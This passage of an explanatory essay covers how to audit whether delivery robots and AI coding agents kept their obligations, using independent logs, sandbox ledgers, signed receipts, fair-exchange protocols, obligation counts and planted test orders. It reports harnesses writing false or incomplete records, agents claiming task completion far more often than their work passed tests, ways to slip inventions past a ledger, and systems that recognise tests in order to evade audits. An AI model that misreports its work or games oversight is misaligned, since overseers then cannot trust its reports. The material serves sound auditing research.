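False entries matter more to the pharmacy than to Zhao's firm. The firm's claim restricts what its agent may do, so the danger is that the agent leaves a violation out of the log. The pharmacy wants to know whether the robot made every delivery it owed. Leaving out a delivery makes the operator look worse, while an invented "delivered at 13:58" entry hides a breach.

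Independent writers also make mistakes. A gateway can lose a message or record it twice, and a locker sensor that fails to register a parcel would make a kept obligation look broken. The impossibility result still stands, but a verdict of "supported" or "contradicted" is only as reliable as the instrument that recorded the evidence.

One fair objection is that Zhao requires a sound rule, which can never be wrong, whereas professional auditors work with samples and accept some risk of error. The paper leaves that approach aside. If the pharmacy has compared 500 of the operator's logs with its own lockers and found them accurate, it can reasonably give some weight to the next log. The log can still be useful evidence, even though the theorem shows that it cannot prove the claim. Zhao has not yet tested the method on real records.

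Independence may be the hardest assumption to satisfy. In the example, different teams at one firm run the agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway. An internal auditor might accept that separation, but a client who suspects the whole firm would have to treat all three records as the audited party's own, so they could never support the firm's claim. The gateway must also be the only route for outgoing mail, since an agent that can reach a second mail server can send messages that bypass the gateway. The pharmacy would face both problems if its only second source were a temperature log from another department of the robot's operator.

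## How does a record written by someone else expose what the executor left out?

Suppose that a separate company runs the lockers and keeps its own log of parcels going in and out. The pharmacy then has an independent record, one that the executor neither writes nor can alter. Reconciliation means comparing two records in both directions to find entries that only one of them holds. The two logs for one afternoon might look like this:

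| Event | Robot's log | Lockers' log | What the pharmacy can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-308 put into locker 4 | 13:52 | 13:52 | Both records support the delivery |
| P-311 put into locker 6 | 13:58 | no entry | The robot may have invented the delivery |
| P-315 put into locker 2 | 14:20 | 14:21 | Probably one event timed by two clocks |
| P-308 removed from locker 4 with the robot's code | no entry | 14:35 | The robot left out the removal |

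If the pharmacy only looked up the robot's entries in the lockers' log, it would notice the doubtful delivery of P-311 but not the removal of P-308. To find the removal, it has to look up the lockers' entries in the robot's log. A changed entry can show up in both checks. If the robot had logged P-315 at 13:50, its entry would match nothing in the lockers' log, and the lockers' entry for 14:21 would match nothing in the robot's.

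Before comparing the two logs, the pharmacy must decide which events should appear in both. The lockers do not record the temperature inside the robot, so a temperature reading with no match is no cause for suspicion. The pharmacy must also allow for small differences between the clocks. And it must match each locker entry to only one robot entry, or the robot could log one delivery twice and its operator could charge for both.

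An unmatched entry shows that the records disagree, but not which one is wrong. For example, the sensor in locker 6 may have missed P-311. Reconciliation also cannot find an event missing from both logs, such as the robot leaving a parcel on the floor in front of the lockers.

### Records that only the harness writes

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested reconciliation on coding agents. The executor in their tests includes a harness, the program that passes messages between a language model and its tools and also writes the record of the run.

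The audit first examined sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept only an append-only log written by the framework itself, in one case with a checksum. A language model judged this from the source code, and a model from another vendor also found no independently checkable record in any of the sixteen. People checked a sample of the audit's other findings but not this one.

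Dai and colleagues also added a hash chain to the record of a harness called aider and then made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced, and the chain still verified in all 28.

Harnesses also lose entries without anyone interfering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, it left replies out of the record for this reason or because a call had an invalid argument, yet each record looked complete. Across 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

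### Readers with nothing to compare

Dai and colleagues gave records of programming tasks to three language models and asked what fault each run had dealt with. Claude Sonnet 5 identified the fault in 91% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74%. Given only the final code, no model identified it in more than 17% of runs.

The models were much worse at judging where their own evidence came from. They had to quote the passages they relied on, and software identified who had written each one. All three overestimated the share of their evidence that came from something other than the agent's own words, by 18 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5, 46 for DeepSeek and 55 for Gemini.

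The researchers then made altered copies of 115 records, with one item removed, changed or added in each copy. The models read the originals and copies in separate sessions. Twenty people also took part. Three of them read each record, and the majority decided.

| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Clean originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
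| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

Gemini detected the most alterations, but it also raised far more false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 records have been altered. At these rates, Claude Sonnet 5 would flag 94 records, of which 49 had been altered. Gemini would flag 463, of which 85 had been altered, so an auditor would have to investigate almost half the records to find those 85.

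These rates apply to careful alterations. Dai and colleagues revised their alteration software until a strong model, shown both versions side by side, could pick out the altered one no more often than chance. Clumsier changes would presumably be easier to notice.

Omissions were particularly hard to detect. When the researchers asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest records. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones. Claude Sonnet 5 rejected all 14 records with an invented sentence, while DeepSeek rejected 11 of them, the same number as for honest records.

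### A ledger outside the harness

Dai and colleagues ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that kept a second record, the ledger, outside the harness's control. The ledger recorded two things that a harness cannot avoid: every message to and from the model, and every process started and file changed on the computer.

Software then compared the ledger with the harness's record item by item. It reported an item found only in the ledger as an omission, and an item found only in the record as an invention or a rewrite. Each record format needed a rule of 15 to 26 lines for splitting the file into items, plus a list of exemptions for text that a harness is allowed to write itself, such as an error message it sends to the model.

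| Records | False or altered records reported | Clean records flagged in error |
|---|---|---|
| Aider's 28 false records | 28 of 28 | not measured |
| Runs with Claude Sonnet 5, on which the team wrote the rules | 98 of 115 | not measured |
| Runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, on which it wrote no splitting rule | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 (37 with only the exemptions named beforehand) |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, with all rules fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

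The GPT-5.5 runs are the best evidence, because the researchers could not adjust the rules to fit the records. They did adjust them for the DeepSeek runs. Most of the 37 false alarms there occurred because a run's last tool output never goes back to the model, so the ledger of model traffic does not contain it. The researchers had planned an exemption for this in one format and extended it to two more after reading the records.

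The zero in the last row is for the search for inventions and rewrites, which flagged none of the 84 clean records, meaning those the experimenters had not altered. The search for omissions flagged 15 of them because SWE-agent itself had dropped tool calls. SWE-agent had refused replies in 19 of these runs, so the search apparently did not report every case. When the researchers compared the 199 clean records from the last two tests with ledgers from other runs, the software flagged every one, so the rules were not simply too lenient to flag anything.

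### Ways past the ledger

An attacker who knows the rules can look for gaps in them. Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add one undetectable invention to each of 50 records in each of two rounds. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed. The other 35 copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, and all passed, because the software checked only whether the model had ever produced the sentence. A stricter version let each ledger item support only one item in the record. It caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

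A harness can also give the model the same false result that it writes in the record. In another experiment, added software changed failing test results into passing ones before either the model or the record received them, so the model traffic agreed with the record. But the ledger also held each test's exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure. Checking the exit codes exposed the falsified results in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change, and raised no alarm in 14 control runs.

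Model traffic cannot reveal that a robot's software has wrongly concluded that the parcel is in locker 4. The pharmacy still needs a record of the locker to detect that error. Exit codes also capture little of what happened, since they do not include what a program printed. One of the two alterations missed in the GPT-5.5 runs was a change to a final tool output, for which the ledger held only the exit code.

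Dai and colleagues do not trust the harness, but they assume that the operator running the sandbox is honest. The pharmacy cannot assume this if the robot's operator keeps the ledger. It could, however, check the ledger against the model provider's own copies of the calls. The researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly. But a provider has no record of what the robot's arm did.

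The experiments covered five harnesses, one operator and fourteen tasks of at most seven minutes each. Error rates could be quite different for a robot that works all day.

### Receipts signed by the service

A ledger like this requires somebody to control the executor's connections. *Notarized Agents* proposes a protocol called Sello, which relies instead on the services that an agent uses. Each service signs a counterpart receipt, a receipt that comes from the party that received the action. With the pharmacy as the agent's owner and the locker as the service, it would work like this:

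1. The robot carries a signed authorisation token that contains the pharmacy's public encryption key.
2. It presents the token when it asks the locker to open.
3. The locker checks the token's signature, then opens or refuses.
4. The locker writes a receipt with the type of action, digests of the request and the response, the result ("success", "error" or "denied") and the time.
5. It encrypts the receipt with the pharmacy's key and signs it with its own.
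6. It sends the receipt to a public append-only log, which returns an inclusion proof.

To read its receipts, the pharmacy computes the token's digest and queries the log for every entry that contains it. It checks each inclusion proof, looks up the locker's public key, checks the signature and decrypts the contents.

The pharmacy's key is inside the token so that the robot cannot substitute another key, and make the receipts unreadable to the pharmacy, without invalidating the token's signature. The encryption hides the receipts' contents from the log's operator and the public, but anyone can still see which service signed each receipt and which receipts belong to the same token. Receipts also cover refused requests, which Zhang's kernel log omits.

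The protocol also accounts for a stolen signing key. A thief with the locker's key could put any time on a false receipt, but could not change the time the log added it. The pharmacy therefore uses the log's time, rejecting receipts added after the key was revoked and keeping earlier ones.

Receipts need little storage or computing time. Each takes 467 bytes, however large the action. On a laptop, the median time was 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to check one, and an owner could check 100,000 in about 32 seconds. These timings come from a simulated log on the same machine, so they leave out the time needed to send a receipt to a real log. A service could send the receipt after it has answered the agent.

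### Receipts that never arrive

If the agent does not call a service, no service signs anything. The pharmacy's log would be empty whether the robot stayed in its charging bay or handed the parcel to a stranger. A missing locker receipt at least gives the pharmacy a reason to ask questions about the delivery, because it expects one. But no service would sign a receipt if the operator disclosed the patient's name.

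The log may also return an incomplete set even if its operator is honest. Sello's first version uses Rekor, an existing public log, which may not support searches by token digest without extra software. The pharmacy might also search a different log from the one the locker used. It could download the whole log instead of relying on the search, but that takes a lot of resources. Alternatively, the log could sign a statement that its answer contains every match, but Sello does not yet provide for that.

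If the locker company colludes with the robot's operator, it can sign a receipt for a delivery that never took place. *Notarized Agents* suggests looking for receipts from other services. A real trip might also involve the building's door and lift, so a locker receipt with nothing from either would look suspicious. The missing receipts are evidence only if those services take part.

The paper puts adoption of receipts in 2026 at zero and concedes that services have no reason to issue them. It suggests this could change if regulators required receipts, if payment depended on them, or if customers paid more for services that issued them.

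### Why a recipient may refuse to sign

Some recipients have a reason to withhold a receipt. Suppose the robot delivers by hand to a clinic, which pays the operator for each signed receipt. The clerk could take the parcel and refuse to sign, so a missing counterpart receipt does not prove that the robot failed to deliver. If the clerk signs first, though, the robot could leave with both the receipt and the parcel.

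Researchers have studied the digital version of this problem for decades. A fair exchange gives both parties what they expected or gives neither anything of value. Schunter (2000) describes certified mail as a fair exchange of data for a receipt. Kremer, Markowitch and Zhou (2002), in *An Intensive Survey of Fair Non-repudiation Protocols*, distinguish two kinds of evidence. The recipient wants proof of who sent the message, and the sender wants proof that the recipient received it. With both kinds, neither party can later deny having taken part, which is what "non-repudiation" means.

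Two parties who distrust each other cannot guarantee a fair exchange on their own. *Fair Exchange*, by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, presents the proof and credits it to Even and Yacobi's 1980 work. Suppose the operator wants to exchange a temperature file for the clinic's signed receipt, and some protocol makes this fair using only messages between the two.

- The protocol has to end, so there is a first round, n, after which the operator has the receipt. After round n − 1 it did not.
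- The clinic does not trust the operator, so it takes part in round n only if it already obtained the file in some earlier round n′ < n.
- After round n′, the clinic therefore has the file while the operator still has no receipt. If the clinic stops there, the exchange is unfair, which contradicts the assumption.

Pagnia and colleagues assume a network with no limit on delays, where a party cannot tell a slow partner from one that has quit. Limiting delays would not solve the problem. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved a similar result for a synchronous system, in which messages arrive within known time limits. They showed that a solution requires some identified process that all the others can trust in advance.

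The proof rules out only a guarantee of fairness within the exchange. Pagnia and colleagues also list weaker forms, in which a court later makes the clinic pay or the operator receives compensation. For a routine parcel, the threat of a lawsuit or lost business may well be enough.

The simplest solution is a third party that collects both items, checks them and passes them on. A parcel locker run by a separate company does something similar. It takes the parcel and issues the receipt itself, so the clinic cannot keep the parcel and withhold the receipt. But the locker can confirm only what its sensors measure, which probably doesn't include the medicine inside the box.

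The locker also helps with deadlines. Pagnia and colleagues point out that only the recipient knows when an item sent over a network arrived. A recipient can claim that it came too late to be useful, and even a trusted third party cannot tell whether this is true. If the clinic writes the receipt, it also chooses the time on it, and the operator may be unable to show that the parcel arrived at 13:52 rather than 14:10.

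### Sending a file and its key separately

Zhou and Gollmann (1996), in *A fair non-repudiation protocol*, give the third party very little to do. In the description by Bella and Paulson, in *Mechanical Proofs about a Non-Repudiation Protocol*, the operator would send its temperature file to the clinic in five steps:

1. The operator encrypts the file with a key K. It sends the clinic the encrypted file and a label for the exchange, with a signature over both.
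2. The clinic returns a signed receipt for the encrypted file, which it cannot read yet.
3. The operator sends K and the label, signed, to the third party.
4. The third party publishes a signed statement that K belongs to this label, and the clinic fetches it.
5. The operator fetches the same statement.

The operator now has the clinic's receipt and the published statement. The clinic has the operator's signature and the same statement, and it can decrypt the file. Either can take these documents to a judge, who need not have watched the exchange.

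Neither side gains anything by stopping early. If the clinic refuses to sign at step 2, it has only an unreadable file. If the operator withholds K after step 2, it has the clinic's receipt but no published statement, and it needs both to win a dispute. Kim, Park and Baek, in *Improving Fairness and Privacy of Zhou-Gollmann's Fair Non-repudiation Protocol*, object that the outcome still depends on whether the sender, here the operator, submits the key. The clinic cannot force the operator to submit it and has already signed for a file it cannot read.

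Bella and Paulson checked the protocol with Isabelle, a program for verifying mathematical proofs. They proved that the evidence is valid and the exchange is fair for any number of participants and simultaneous sessions. With small changes, the proofs still hold when an attacker can forge messages and use the signing keys of corrupt participants. The proofs assume that the third party is honest and that its key is safe.

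The evidence shows that the clinic *could* read the file, because it had accepted the encrypted version and K was available, but not that anyone there fetched K or opened the file. If the robot's notice of a failed delivery is sent this way, the contract should specify whether the duty is to make the notice available or to get somebody to read it.

### A third party for disputes only

The third party in this protocol has to act in every exchange. The next year, Zhou and Gollmann's *Efficient non-repudiation protocol* (1997) presented a variant that involves the third party only when one side cannot obtain the evidence it expects.

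*Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, by Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, applies the same idea to exchanges of signatures, such as an electronic cheque for an electronic airline ticket. The protocol is "optimistic" because it needs the third party only if somebody cheats or a computer crashes. One party encrypts the secret needed to complete its signature so that only the third party can decrypt it. The encryption is verifiable, meaning that the other party can check that the encrypted text contains the right secret without learning it. If the first party then disappears, the third party can recover the genuine signature for the other party instead of issuing a certificate that one is owed.

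Earlier optimistic protocols depended on a time limit, which could leave one party waiting far too long if it was long and exposed the other to being cheated if it was short. In the protocol by Asokan and colleagues, either party can end the exchange fairly at any time by contacting a third party, and the two don't need synchronized clocks. The third party must be honest and eventually answer.

Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues proved in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* that in any fair, timely optimistic protocol, an optimistic party gives its opponent an advantage. For example, if the clinic waits for the operator's signature instead of calling in the third party, the operator may gain time to look for a better offer.

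These methods work less well for parcels. Pagnia and colleagues call an item generatable if the third party can produce it when its owner refuses to hand it over, and they advise the owner of such an item to send it last. The clinic's receipt is generatable because it is a signature, so the robot should deliver first and the clinic should sign afterwards. If the clinic refuses to sign, the operator can ask the third party for the receipt, but must first prove that it made the delivery. The third party can check a temperature file itself and pass it on to the clinic, but for a parcel it needs evidence from a locker, a camera or a witness.

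### Protocols that participants can check only separately

A delivery usually combines several agreements, and combining them can make them harder to check. *Composing and Verifying Commitment-Based Multiagent Protocols* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2015) examines when the participants in a protocol can tell whether the others have kept their commitments. This is easy in a shop, where the customer and the shopkeeper both see the money and the goods change hands. When a courier delivers the goods to the customer's home, only the courier and the customer see the handover. The shopkeeper, who owes the delivery, therefore has little basis for answering a customer who complains that nothing arrived.

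The shopkeeper could accept the courier's word. Baldoni and colleagues therefore define two standards. A protocol is strictly verifiable if the participants can observe the events that bring each commitment into force and fulfil it. It is weakly verifiable if they may also rely on claims from parties they trust. They show that combining two weakly verifiable protocols can produce one that is not even weakly verifiable.

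A version of their proof with lockers uses two agreements:

- The locker company undertakes to the pharmacy to put a parcel into locker 4. Only the company sees this happen, and it reports the event to the pharmacy.
- An insurer makes a commitment to a clinic: C(insurer, clinic, parcel in locker 4, insurance cover begins).

The pharmacy can check the first agreement because it receives the report. The second agreement technically meets the weaker standard on its own, because the definition covers only events that can occur within the agreement, and the delivery occurs elsewhere. Once the agreements are combined, the definition also covers the delivery. But neither the insurer nor the clinic sees the parcel or receives the report, so the clinic cannot tell whether the insurer's commitment has come into force.

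Baldoni and colleagues repair such combinations by adding messages. For every relevant event that some participants cannot observe, they choose a participant who can and have it report the event to the others. The report is itself a commitment, of a kind they call dialectical:

C_d(courier, shopkeeper, true, goods delivered)

Here the courier promises that the statement "goods delivered" is true, rather than promising to deliver the goods, and it is liable if the statement is false. The participants agree to treat such a claim as if they had observed the event. Baldoni and colleagues prove that the extended protocol is weakly verifiable if at least one participant observes each relevant event and everybody adopts this rule.

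The proof shows that the participants will *accept* that a commitment was kept, which Baldoni and colleagues explicitly distinguish from whether it was actually kept. If the courier lies, the shopkeeper's records will show a fulfilled commitment even though the customer has no goods. The courier is liable for the lie, but that helps only if someone discovers it.

The repair allows any participant who observed the event to make the claim, so the claim's reliability depends heavily on who makes it. A courier that owes the shop this delivery has an interest in reporting it, so its claim is a self-reported receipt with a penalty attached. The customer also saw the handover but may deny it to get a refund. A locker company that is paid the same whether or not the parcel arrives has less reason to lie than the courier or the customer.

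## How can a verifier notice an obligation that was never recorded?

Suppose the pharmacy gives the robot 50 orders in one week. The robot carries out 45 of them, and its operator enters only those 45 in the job list. Each entry has a receipt signed by the locker company, the hash chain is intact, and the operator reports that the robot kept 45 commitments out of 45. Reconciling the job list with the lockers' log reveals no discrepancy, because the five undelivered parcels appear in neither.

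An executor that decides which obligations enter the record can report 100% however badly it works, by leaving out its failures. If it met 45 of 50 obligations, for example, it can record only those 45. Obligations can also go unrecorded without any dishonesty by the operator, because a message gets lost or the software reads an order with two requirements as if it had one. The verifier therefore needs a list of obligations, or at least a count or a sample of them, from a source other than the operator.

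### The creditor's own copy

The simplest such list is the one the creditor keeps. When the robot accepts an order, the pharmacy saves the order and the signed acceptance. Without the signature, the operator could claim that the pharmacy made the order up. If no acceptance arrives, the pharmacy learns soon after 13:00 that nobody has agreed to make the delivery, and it still has time to send somebody else.

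Two honest parties can keep complete copies and still disagree about what one owes the other. Chopra and Singh (2015), in *Generalized Commitment Alignment*, study parties who exchange messages without a central record, so that each works out the current commitments from the messages it has sent and received. With the robot and the pharmacy in place of their Alice and Bob, one of their scenarios runs like this:

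1. At 13:00 the robot accepts order 5521, and the pharmacy receives the acceptance.
2. At 13:04 the pharmacy releases the robot from the order.
3. At 13:05, before the release arrives, the robot sends its acceptance a second time.

The robot's and the pharmacy's copies of the record are both complete and truthful, but they list the same entries in a different sequence. The robot's copy reads "accepted, accepted, released", so the robot owes nothing. The pharmacy's copy reads "accepted, released, accepted", so the robot appears to have taken the order on again.

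A cancellation and a payment can also cross in transit. Alice offers Bob a book for $12 and withdraws the offer while his payment is on its way. According to Bob's messages, he paid while the offer stood and she owes him the book, but according to hers, the offer had already ended when he accepted it.

Chopra and Singh call two parties aligned on a commitment C if

creditor's messages imply C ⇒ debtor's messages imply C

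The condition applies in only one direction, because a creditor who expects something the debtor doesn't recognise will probably not get it, while a duty that only the debtor knows about disappoints nobody.

Chopra and Singh give every transaction a number that cannot be reused after a release or cancellation. The second acceptance of order 5521 then has no effect, whatever sequence the messages arrive in, and a renewed delivery needs a new number. The creditor must also tell the debtor when a commitment's condition has been met, and the debtor must tell the creditor when it has fulfilled a commitment. They prove that a system whose members send these notices can always progress back towards alignment if every message eventually arrives.

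In this model, a party's obligations depend on the messages it has sent and received, not on its internal files. So an operator that accepts order 5521 and then deletes it from the job list still owes the delivery, and the pharmacy's copy of the acceptance proves it.

The pharmacy's copy covers only commitments that the pharmacy took part in making. Neither the patient nor an insurer has a copy. The pharmacy's own list may also be missing duties that come from a regulation or a handling guide that nobody has broken down into separate obligations.

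### A list derived from the instructions

In *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026), Li, Ma and colleagues had a language model, which they call the compiler, draw up the list in a separate run from the agent that did the work. The compiler sees none of the agent's work and reads only what the agent can also see: the task, the files in the agent's workspace, and skill files, which are reusable instructions for a particular kind of work. They tested this on SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks in which an agent uses tools to produce files, such as a web page that displays data. Although the compiler and agent ran separately, GPT-5.6 Sol served both as the compiler and as one of the agents tested.

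The compiler splits this material into passages and extracts individual directions, linking each to its source passage. It is supposed to mark every passage as binding, advisory, impossible to enforce reliably, or left over. A reader can then see which requirements the compiler left unenforced, which would be impossible if it had skipped them without marking them.

The compiler extracted 509 directions. Seven models then did the tasks without further supervision, and each satisfied between 79.6% and 86.4% of the directions. The share of tasks they claimed to have completed exceeded the share that passed the benchmark's own tests by 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points. (Li and colleagues write that every valid run ended in a claim of completion, which would make this gap equal to the failure rate. In their results that is true of only three of the seven models, so the exact figures for the other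 four deserve some caution.)

They also built SpecHarness, which keeps the list out of the agent's reach. The agent can ask to finish, but the system accepts the task as finished only when approved checks have confirmed every binding obligation. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, including those for a version of the system that ignored obligations from the skill files.

| Set-up | Passed the benchmark's tests | Directions not satisfied | Accepted as complete but failed the tests |
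|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 71.3% | 13.6% | 28.7% |
| SpecHarness without obligations from skill files | 77.0% | 12.0% | 14.9% |
| Full SpecHarness | 85.1% | 6.3% | 6.9% |

Leaving out one source of obligations more than doubled the share of tasks that the system wrongly accepted. The remaining checks were unchanged but covered a shorter list.

The comparison with the agent alone is less direct, because SpecHarness also tells the agent what is missing and lets it try again. Averaged over the seven models, the pass rate rose from 61.1% to 73.1% and wrong acceptances fell from 32.8% to 12.8%. The models processed about 53% more text and took 24% longer, not counting the compiler's work.

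The list's completeness can be judged against 81 directions that Li and colleagues annotated by hand in 14 separate tasks. The best of seven candidate compilers, again GPT-5.6 Sol, found 77 of them, and the weakest found 65. On the 87 main tasks, the candidates extracted between 468 and 521 directions, so the list depends noticeably on which model writes it. Of the benchmark's 585 tests, which the compiler never saw, 573 dealt with the same general kind of requirement as some direction on the chosen list, but only 406 matched one closely.

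Even a direction on the list may not be enforced. SpecHarness enforces only requirements that it can check reliably, and 35 of the 164 failures that remained with SpecHarness in use involved other requirements.

A pharmacy could run its orders and cold-storage guide through a compiler and compare the result with the operator's job list. The pharmacy should run the compiler itself, because an operator that chooses which documents the compiler reads can still shorten the list. It would also be sensible to use a different model from the robot's, since the same model may overlook the same sentence when it reads the guide for each party. The experiments did not measure that risk. A compiler also cannot find a requirement that the parties agreed only by telephone.

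### Making the totals balance

Whoever holds an independent list can number the obligations on it and require the executor's report to satisfy

issued = fulfilled + cancelled + open

Here "cancelled" includes releases, and an overdue obligation stays open until somebody settles it. Suppose the pharmacy issues 40 orders in a day, 25 of them for refrigerated medicine. That makes 40 duties to deliver and 25 duties to keep a parcel cold. In the evening the operator reports these figures:

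| Duty | Issued, by the pharmacy's count | Fulfilled | Cancelled | Open | Total reported | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 40 | 36 | 2 | 2 | 40 | 0 |
| Keep cold | 25 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 23 | 2 |
| Both | 65 | 57 | 3 | 3 | 63 | 2 |

A count of orders would have balanced at 40, but a count of duties shows that two are missing. If each duty has its own number, the pharmacy can see that the missing ones belong to orders 5517 and 5530. The software may have read those orders as ordinary parcels, or the boxes may have got warm and somebody removed the duties. The pharmacy can't tell which from the totals, but it can now ask about those two parcels.

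The figure for duties issued has to come from the pharmacy, because the operator's own books can balance even if some duties are missing. They show 63 duties issued and 63 accounted for. An insurer who sees only those books could look for gaps in the pharmacy's numbering, but there would be no gap if the missing duties were the last of the day. The pharmacy should therefore also tell the insurer the last number it used.

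Totals can balance even when a duty is in the wrong column. An operator could record a dropped duty as "cancelled", and the pharmacy would discover this only by comparing the recorded cancellations with those it had sent. The duty to notify is harder to count because it begins only when the robot cannot deliver, and the robot may be the only party that detects this. The pharmacy could issue that duty with every order and let the operator close it as "not triggered", but the pharmacy would then need evidence that nothing had triggered it.

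Counting gets more complicated when one instruction goes to several machines. Abak (2026), in *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation*, sets out rules for instructions such as "stop" or "suspend". If the pharmacy recalls a medicine and tells four robots to stop delivering it, an acknowledgement from one robot is no evidence about the other three. Abak therefore treats each pair of an instruction i and a required target t as a separate obligation. With I for the set of instructions and Tᵢ for the targets of instruction i, the obligations are

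O = {(i, t) : i ∈ I and t ∈ Tᵢ}

Each pair must fall into exactly one of seven classes: confirmed, explicit failure, unconfirmed, substitution (the target received different content), conflict, invalid or indeterminate. The seven counts must add up to the number of pairs. A second equation covers the instructions themselves:

|I| = instructions with at least one target + instructions with none

Suppose the pharmacy sends the recall to four robots and a second instruction to "every robot carrying batch 7", and the operator's lookup finds no such robot. The two instructions produce four pairs, all from the recall. A report that counted only pairs would look the same if somebody had deleted the second instruction. Under Abak's rules, the report must list the second instruction and the rule that matched no robots, so the pharmacy can question the lookup.

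The order of work matters as well. Abak requires the verifier to construct the expected pairs from the issuer's side before using any acknowledgements. A verifier who built the list from the acknowledgements would leave out every robot that never answered. (If a listed robot stays silent, its pair is only "unconfirmed", because silence alone does not show what happened.)

A list of targets can still omit machines. If the operator runs five robots but declares only four, four acknowledgements will satisfy both equations while the fifth keeps delivering the recalled medicine. Abak warns about this and requires the report to state whether anyone has verified that the list covers every relevant machine or its author has merely declared it complete. The document is an individual Internet-Draft, not a standard, and so far lists no independent implementation.

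### Programs that cannot lose an obligation

Software can also lose an obligation after recording it correctly. For example, it may read order 5521, hit an error at the next step and move on to order 5522. Programmers can guard against this by treating each obligation as a resource that the program must bring to a final state.

In *obligation.rs*, a source file from the database project FrankenSQLite, the program first reserves an obligation, which enters it in a ledger. It must later mark the obligation as committed (fulfilled) or aborted (deliberately given up). If the program discards an obligation that is still reserved, clean-up code automatically marks it as leaked. During testing, a leak stops the program with an error. In normal operation, the ledger records the leak and where the obligation came from, and the surrounding software must close the affected connection.

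The ledger can report how many obligations are in each state, like the pharmacy's evening totals. But the clean-up code runs only when the program discards an obligation, so one it never discards stays reserved. The file keeps the ledger in memory and has no code to preserve it through a power cut. The program could also mark an obligation as committed without doing the work.

FrankenSQLite also provides a message queue designed to discard its oldest message when full and add one to a counter. A comment in the code restricts the queue to unimportant readings and forbids its use for anything critical to safety. If a robot sent its temperature readings through such a queue, the queue could fill up and discard the 11 °C reading without any fault in the software, and only the counter would show that a message had been lost.

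A ledger of this kind catches a leak when it happens. *Honesty by Typing*, by Bartoletti, Scalas and colleagues, describes a check that can rule out a leak before the program runs. In their model, programs advertise contracts, and a broker connects two programs whose contracts fit together. Each program must then send and accept the messages it promised. A program is honest if it can always reach the next step its contracts require, whatever the other programs do, even if they are hostile.

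In their example, a shop sells bananas, and when it has none in stock it orders them from a distributor for €2 and quotes the customer €3. The shop's program has no instruction for what to do if the customer then cancels. It neither pays the distributor nor cancels the order, so the shop unintentionally breaks its contract with the distributor. A hostile customer could order and cancel repeatedly, ruining the shop's reputation without breaking any contract.

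No algorithm can decide for every program whether it is honest. Bartoletti and colleagues therefore use a type system, a set of rules that a computer can apply to the program's text in finite time. They prove that every complete program that passes is honest. Some honest programs fail the check, including one whose only flaw is a branch that can never run. This error is acceptable for a verifier because a failure only means that somebody has to look more closely.

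The guarantee covers only contracts that the program advertises. Bartoletti and colleagues call a program that advertises none "vacuously honest", since it has nothing to break. A robot whose software never turned order 5521 into a contract would therefore pass. Similarly, FrankenSQLite's ledger would show no leaks if the program had reserved nothing. The pharmacy still has to establish that its obligations entered the system. The contracts also contain no deadlines, so a robot could pass and still deliver at 15:00.

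### Planted test orders

An insurer or regulator with no copy of the orders and no access to the program can still create some obligations for the operator by posing as an ordinary customer and placing test orders. It keeps a list of these orders and later looks for them in the operator's books. This also works for duties that depend on an event. If the operator must record every time a box exceeds 8 °C, the insurer can send a dummy parcel with a small heater inside.

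The number of tests needed follows from a short calculation. Let q be the share of obligations that the operator's system drops, and suppose that it drops each test with the same probability, independently of the others. One test then enters the record with probability 1 − q, and all n tests enter it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance that at least one goes missing, so that the insurer notices, is

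1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the system drops 2% of obligations, 100 tests have a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, chance of catching at least one omission. Raising that chance to 95% takes at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3 tests, which rounds up to 149.

| Share of obligations dropped | Tests needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For small q, the number of tests needed is roughly 3/q, so rare omissions take many tests to find. If all 149 tests appear in the books, the operator may still be dropping some orders, but an operator dropping 2% or more would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean result. If a test is missing, the insurer learns that the books are incomplete but not which genuine orders are absent.

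Omissions may also cluster. If the dropped 2% are all orders placed after 20:00, test orders placed in the morning will never find them, so the insurer should spread its tests at random across the kinds of order that real customers place.

The result is worse if the executor can recognise a test. Suppose it recognises a share r of the tests and handles those perfectly. The chance of detection falls to

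1 − (1 − q(1 − r))ⁿ

If q is 2% and the insurer places 100 tests, a system that recognises nine tests in ten reduces the chance from 87% to about 18%. If it recognises every test, the chance is zero however many the insurer places.

### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

For years, Volkswagen cheated on American emissions tests of its diesel cars. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017), people at the company realised they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the new limits on nitrogen oxides and attract enough buyers, so their engineers wrote software to pass the test instead.

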